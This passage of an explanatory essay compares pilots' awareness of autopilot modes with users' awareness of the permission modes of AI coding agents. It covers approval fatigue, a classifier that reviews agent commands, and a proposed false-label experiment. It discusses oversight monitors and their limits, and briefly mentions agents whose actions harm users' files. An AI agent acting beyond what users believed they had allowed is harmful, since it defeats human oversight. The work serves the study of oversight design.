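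This result also casts doubt on designs that rely on raw data, because most pilots failed to notice the abnormal descent rate in time. Researchers could also use this test to evaluate the green borders. If two in twelve pilots catch the error with a standard display, they would need about 30 pilots per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to half.

### Labels that describe the manoeuvre

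Feary and colleagues worked on what the labels mean. The MD-11's FMA shows how the aircraft is being controlled, such as PITCH when it holds its speed by raising or lowering its nose and IDLE when the engines are at idle. Pilots have to work out the intended manoeuvre from these labels, and one pair of labels can stand for several manoeuvres.

For example, a controller may keep the aircraft high past the point where it should have started down. The automation then descends at a higher speed to get back to the planned path quickly. In another case, the planned path is too steep, so the automation holds the speed steady until the path becomes shallower. The FMA shows PITCH and IDLE in both cases, and only the speed target differs. The new display showed LATE DESCENT in the first case and DESCENT OVERSPEED in the second. Its other labels included CLIMB, CRUISE and EARLY DESCENT.

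Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle with the automation fully engaged. One group had the existing display, a second had the same display and up to two hours of training on the vertical guidance, and a third had that training and the new display. The researchers stopped the simulator eight times and asked what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. They left the instruments visible, so this tested whether pilots understood the labels, not whether they had noticed them.

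| Correct answers | Existing display | Existing display and training | New display and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next set of FMA labels | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| What the aircraft was doing now | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| All questions on the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| All questions on the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The pilots with the new display did best on every measure, although they had the least MD-11 experience, averaging 604 hours compared with 1,022 and 1,672 in the other groups. No group had the new display without the training, so their advantage over the untrained group combines the effects of both. The fairest comparison is with the other trained group, which they outscored by five percentage points in predicting the next labels.

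Even that comparison was biased towards the new display. Its users had to predict one vertical label instead of two, and the answer sheets used the same names as the new labels. Feary and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task easier. A pilot could read LATE DESCENT from the screen and choose the matching answer. The pilot would know what the aircraft was doing, which is the purpose of the design, but might not know why or what followed from it.

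Some pilots disliked losing the labels that showed whether pitch or thrust was controlling the speed. Their objection matters because the Asiana crew got into trouble after switching off part of the automation. The new display covered only fully automatic flight, and the researchers wrote that mixed modes cause pilots more difficulty. Plain-word labels would also have to distinguish between modes that behave differently. If VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH both became CRUISE, pilots would lose the only sign that the aircraft would not descend.

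The studies tested different links between looking and acting:

| Study | Looking | Recognising a change | Understanding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glareshield FMA | Fixations | Callouts noted but not compared | Not tested | Not tested |
| Green borders, 2018 | Fixations | Callouts recorded but not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Green borders, 2020 | Fixations | Callouts counted | Not tested | Not tested |
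| Plain-language labels | Not measured | Not tested | Questions on current and next behaviour | Not tested |

### Drawing the path ahead

A vertical situation display can show what the aircraft will do without naming a mode. It shows the flight from the side, plotting altitude against distance ahead. The Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 both have one.

Its value for mode awareness depends on which path it draws. If an aircraft is in VNAV ALT shortly before its planned descent, a line showing the programmed route slopes down at the descent point, as the pilot expects, even though the aircraft will stay level. A line calculated from the active modes continues level past that point, so the pilot can see that the aircraft won't descend without knowing what VNAV ALT means.

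Evans, Etherington and colleagues (2019) tested a display of the second kind in a NASA simulator. The display calculates the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the current state of the automation. At a ground speed of 480 knots, that is 40 nautical miles, so the level line would appear in time for a pilot to change the mode. The experiment examined how useful the prediction was and whether pilots would accept it.

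Researchers at MIT had earlier built a prototype vertical display and tested it with airline pilots in scenarios based on known mode problems. They reported a statistically significant effect in some types of scenario. The display's side view cannot help equally with every mode error, because an aircraft that loses speed control may stay on its planned path for some time.

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposed an "interpreter" display that uses simple graphics to show what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Manufacturers could add it to existing aircraft as an extra screen, without replacing the flight mode annunciator. He reported early evaluation work and argued that a handful of previous redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion and errors.

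*Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, including Mumaw, 2020) compared two related displays with a flight deck modelled on the 787. One, called "Automation Does What?", showed the coming path, and the other showed how the automation was configured. The team recorded gaze and aircraft data but relied on guided discussion and pilots' comments for the comparison. Discussion can reveal which parts of a display pilots find confusing, but pilots' approval of a display is weak evidence that they would catch a wrong mode with it.

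NASA has also tried a narrower remedy for lost airspeed. *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness of Aircraft System* (2019) describes a simulator study in which 26 airline pilots used a display that showed an indication when the automation was no longer controlling airspeed, whereas the green border disappears in that situation.

### What the rules require and what aircraft carry

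The US certification rule for autopilots and flight directors on airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires a display of the current mode, including armed modes and automatic changes. The position of a switch does not count as a mode display, and each pilot must be able to see the indications. The system must also be designed to minimise errors and confusion about what it is doing. According to Li and colleagues, European rules also require displays that minimise crew errors and show the current mode.

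A row of text labels can meet these requirements. The US rule does not specify what share of pilots must notice a mode change or how quickly. A separate rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, which gives regulators grounds to question a confusing mode. A NASA memorandum by Mumaw matches common human performance problems with the existing rules an FAA evaluator could cite against a design.

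In the glareshield paper, Li and colleagues argued that the guidance slows improvement because manufacturers can get approval most cheaply by repeating the familiar FMA with a box around new modes. In 2021, Mumaw wrote that the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little because manufacturers wanted to limit certification risk and training costs and to keep common type ratings, which let pilots fly several versions of an aircraft on one qualification.

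An FAA and industry working group recommended better training in mode awareness in the near term. Its longer-term recommendations include research on interfaces designed around pilots' tasks instead of how the machine works. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* reproduces the group's recommendations.

In late 2025, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) was still asking for clearer displays. In *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), it asks that aircraft show the status of any system that affects the flight path "without any ambiguity or complexity". It also wants aircraft to indicate clearly when such a system reconfigures itself and to let pilots undo the change immediately. Pilots, it says, should learn enough about how the systems are built to know what state the automation is in. IFALPA does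 not specify a display or propose a test that a manufacturer's design would have to pass.

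## What the evidence implies for status displays on AI agents

IFALPA wants aircraft to show clearly when the automation reconfigures itself. People who use AI agents need the same information. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands or clicking through web pages. Coding and browser agents have settings for what they may do without asking, and a few words on the screen show which setting is active. A user who has lost track of the setting may wrongly expect the agent to ask before it deletes a file.

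### Two coding agents and their labels

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal or a code editor. Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes, each with its own label in the terminal's status bar:

| Label | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| manual mode on | Must ask before most edits, commands and network access |
| accept edits on | Edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder without asking |
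| plan mode on | Reads files and proposes changes, but does not edit |
| auto mode on | Acts without asking, while a second model (the classifier) checks its actions |
| don't ask on | Cannot take any action that would have needed the user's approval |
| bypass permissions on | Does almost anything, with no question and no check |

The user steps through the modes with Shift+Tab, and the label changes with each press. The mode can also change as a side effect of answering a prompt. When the agent asks to run a command, one option approves the command and also switches the whole session to auto mode. When the agent presents a plan, approving it ends plan mode and the agent starts editing. Pressing Shift+Tab at that prompt approves the plan instead of just leaving plan mode, much as selecting a new altitude on a 737 has a different effect during ALT ACQ.

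The mode can also change without any action by the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. If an administrator turns auto mode off during a session, a message appears. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so a user who had never chosen a mode could open a session in a different mode than before. A notice about this change appears once.

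Changes that restrict an agent are easier to notice than changes that give it more freedom, because a restricted agent stops and asks a question. When the agent gains freedom, it no longer asks, so the status label may be the only sign of the change.

The same label can also cover different behaviour. In plan mode, the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. If the user has made bypass mode available in a terminal session, the agent still has instructions not to edit, but the software no longer prevents it from doing so.

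Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and these apply in addition to the mode's own settings. Suppose a developer has approved all Python commands. Auto mode suspends a rule this broad, so the classifier checks those commands. If the developer switches to manual mode to be more careful, the rule applies again, and Python commands can run without a classifier check or a request for approval while the label reads "manual mode on".

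OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate settings that determine what it can do on its own. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described them as a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. The sandbox can restrict the agent to reading, let it write in the current workspace, or give it full access. With the policy set to "never", a read-only agent can do little harm, while an agent with full access can do anything without asking. A user has to know both settings, just as a 737 pilot has to know which column MCP SPD is in.

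Codex users change these settings at launch or with the command /permissions, and can type /status to see which folders belong to the workspace. Codex recommends starting with the more permissive preset if the folder is under version control, which keeps a history of changes, and with read-only if it is not.

Another setting sends approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. OpenAI says this changes the reviewer but grants no new permissions. In the Codex app, each review appears with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied". That status shows the outcome of one request but doesn't show what the agent may do next.

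### How far the cockpit comparison holds

Like the FMA, a status bar is a short line of text at the edge of a screen on which the user is reading something else. In both settings, the mode can change without the user asking, though this may be rarer on agents. The automation made about two in five of the mode changes on the Amsterdam to London flights, whereas most of those described in Claude Code's documentation follow from something the user pressed or approved. These are more like the case of the 747-400 pilots, whose new cruise altitude put the aircraft into VNAV ALT as a side effect.

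A mode change can also have delayed consequences in an agent, as it can in a cockpit. An agent that is only reading files behaves the same in manual mode as in "accept edits", and the difference appears when it first changes or deletes something. Even then the user may not see it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code. A developer could review the code, find it correct and not learn that the agent had also installed a program.

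A missed status change is harder to catch with an agent than with an aircraft. A pilot who misses VNAV ALT can still see from the altimeter that the aircraft has not started to descend. An agent's user can read a log and inspect files, but has no instrument that continuously shows the agent's effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about the decisions and data use they couldn't see.

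Airline pilots also train on each aircraft type and fly with a colleague who can question the mode, but an agent's user may have had no training and usually works alone. Mode names can also change after users have learned them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser agent, lists three modes, two of them renamed. The classifier in auto mode checks actions, as a colleague would, but it does not correct a user who is mistaken about the mode.

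A pilot flies one aircraft, but an agent's user may run several sessions, each in its own mode, and the label on one session doesn't show the mode of the others. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. This is a vendor's customer story, so it shows that some people work this way but not how many.

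The greatest difference between a coding agent and an aircraft is that the agent can usually wait for an answer without doing harm, whereas an aircraft cannot stop at the top of descent until somebody confirms the mode. Designers can therefore have the agent ask a question where the FMA only displays a label. How much this helps depends on whether people read the question.

### Approving without reading

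No study appears to have measured how often people notice that an agent's permission mode has changed. Researchers and developers have measured what people do when an agent asks for approval or hands over finished work, but this doesn't show whether people know which mode the agent is in. Someone may approve every request without reading it and still know that the agent is in manual mode. A user who wrongly believes it is in manual mode may get no requests, which leaves no approval decision to measure.

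Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the first problem "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many people approve commands reflexively.

The 97% approval rate alone cannot show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The plans are also a poor comparison, because a user can reject a plan if they prefer another approach, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with.

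Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
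| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate is about 12% to 16%, for similar people in the same situation. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so some may have read the command and judged it harmless in a test. The 747-400 pilots who ignored a false label may have reasoned similarly. Anthropic published the result to justify a new default, and it did not report gaze data that could separate testers who skipped the command from those who read it and did not understand it.

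Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose at random when to show it, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

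In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared individual reviewers' early and later decisions on code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate for the agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, though some reviewers may have learned which submissions to trust.

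*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience does not only make people passive. These users may have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

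### What is known about missed states

The closest evidence on people missing an agent's state concerns errors in its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed every check. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

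A permission change resembles the silent defect, since nothing fails when it happens. Users may also miss the change simply because they are not looking at the window that displays it, in which case the label's colour makes no difference. One of the 12 regular AI users whom the team interviewed beforehand watched YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

Anthropic's figures show how often a mistaken belief about settings could matter. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and rules that cover any Python command were common. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users. Many of these people presumably know what they have allowed. But a rule written months ago for one task still applies, and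 users get no reminder of it from a label that shows only the mode.

### Design consequences

Most of the design advice that follows from the cockpit studies is untested on agents.

| Design | Evidence | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the agent will do next | Pilots with plain-language labels predicted the next mode slightly better, in a test that favoured those labels | Inferred |
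| Word the label by its effect | People watching a flight video called out more changes with green borders around the controlled values | Inferred |
| Signal changes the user did not make | Pilots detected more changes with stronger visual cues or vibration | Inferred |
| Require confirmation when a change widens the agent's powers | None for mode changes; testers approved most dangerous commands | Inferred |
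| Have software check each action | The classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands | Tested by the developer |

The last design reduces the harm from an unread prompt, but it does not help users know which mode they are in.

Showing the next action would help most just before the mode affects what the agent does. An agent about to tidy a folder could display "Next: delete 14 files, without asking". The user could then object without remembering what "accept edits" mode allows.

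Claude Code's labels show why a mode label should describe the mode's effect. "Don't ask on" and "bypass permissions on" both sound permissive and both have a double arrow beside them, but the first mode refuses actions that need approval and the second runs them. "Refuses unapproved actions" and "runs everything unchecked" would be harder to confuse. The label could also include standing rules, as in "asks first, except for Python". *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display show the current mode, how the system works in it and what will cause it to change. This is expert guidance, and no trial has tested it on agents.

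Permission prompts need the same treatment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found 31 in which the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval. The counts come from reports of trouble, so they cannot show how often either practice leads to harm.

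Confirmation is the hardest of these designs to get right, because people stop reading questions that come too often. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 agent actions, 720 of which would have required a person's approval in manual mode. Confirmations would be far less frequent if they were limited to changes that widen the agent's powers. When confirming, users could choose what the agent may now do, such as edit files in one folder or run any command, instead of answering yes or no. The choice would require some thought, but nobody has shown that users would think it through.

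If the user doesn't answer, the agent should stay in the narrower mode. Claude Code already does something like this for commands that would delete critical folders. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown and blocks the command if the user doesn't respond. But switching to auto mode with Shift+Tab requires no confirmation. Bypass mode shows a warning the first time, but normally doesn't show it in later sessions once the user has accepted it.

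According to OpenAI's help page for its Atlas browser, the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to ensure that the user is watching. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that watching does not guarantee attention. The pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and left it engaged are a good example.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

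Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but few users of AI agents have a second person to check the agent's output.

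These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that writes code for an online shop would normally fall outside both groups, but the same agent could fall under Article 14 if an employer used it to rank applicants.

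Article 14 does not mention mode labels or specify what share of users must notice a change. The US rule for autopilots has the same gap. A developer could point to a visible label and a stop button as evidence of oversight, and a regulator would have no measurement for judging whether people could use them in time.

### An experiment with a false status

Researchers could get that measurement by using false labels, as in the 747-400 study. Experienced users of a coding agent would work on a realistic project, on a computer that holds nothing of value, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers would place the status label well away from other text to allow for tracking error.

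During a stretch in which the agent only reads files, the label would change from "manual mode on" to "bypass permissions on" for three minutes. The agent's real permissions would stay the same, so nothing could go wrong and nothing but the label would reveal the change. Researchers would record three things:

1. Whether the participant looked at the label within 10 seconds, within 20 seconds, or at all.
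2. Whether the participant switched the mode back, stopped the agent or asked about the label.
3. Whether the participant could say afterwards which label had appeared and what the agent could have done in that mode.

A participant might see the label and ignore it because nothing bad happened. The session should also include a real change with a consequence, like the change to VNAV ALT. The participant would be told to keep a certain file. Approving a routine request would also switch the agent to "accept edits", and the label would show this accurately. Several minutes later, the agent would start tidying the folder and delete the file unless the participant stepped in. A participant who read the label but thought that "edits" did not include deletion would have seen the mode without understanding it.

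One group could see today's label, another a label that describes the effect, and a third a request for confirmation before the change. If 20% of people with today's label prevented the deletion, the same share as the pilots who corrected VNAV ALT, researchers would need about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 40%. Anthropic recruited 1,053 testers, which suggests that a study of this size is feasible, at least for recording who intervenes. Researchers could limit eye tracking to some of the participants if they didn't have enough equipment.

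Half of each group could supervise one agent and the other half four, with the change occurring in only one agent. If people supervising one agent read the label and people supervising four did not, a clearer label in each window would help little, and developers would have more reason to show the states of all the agents in one place.
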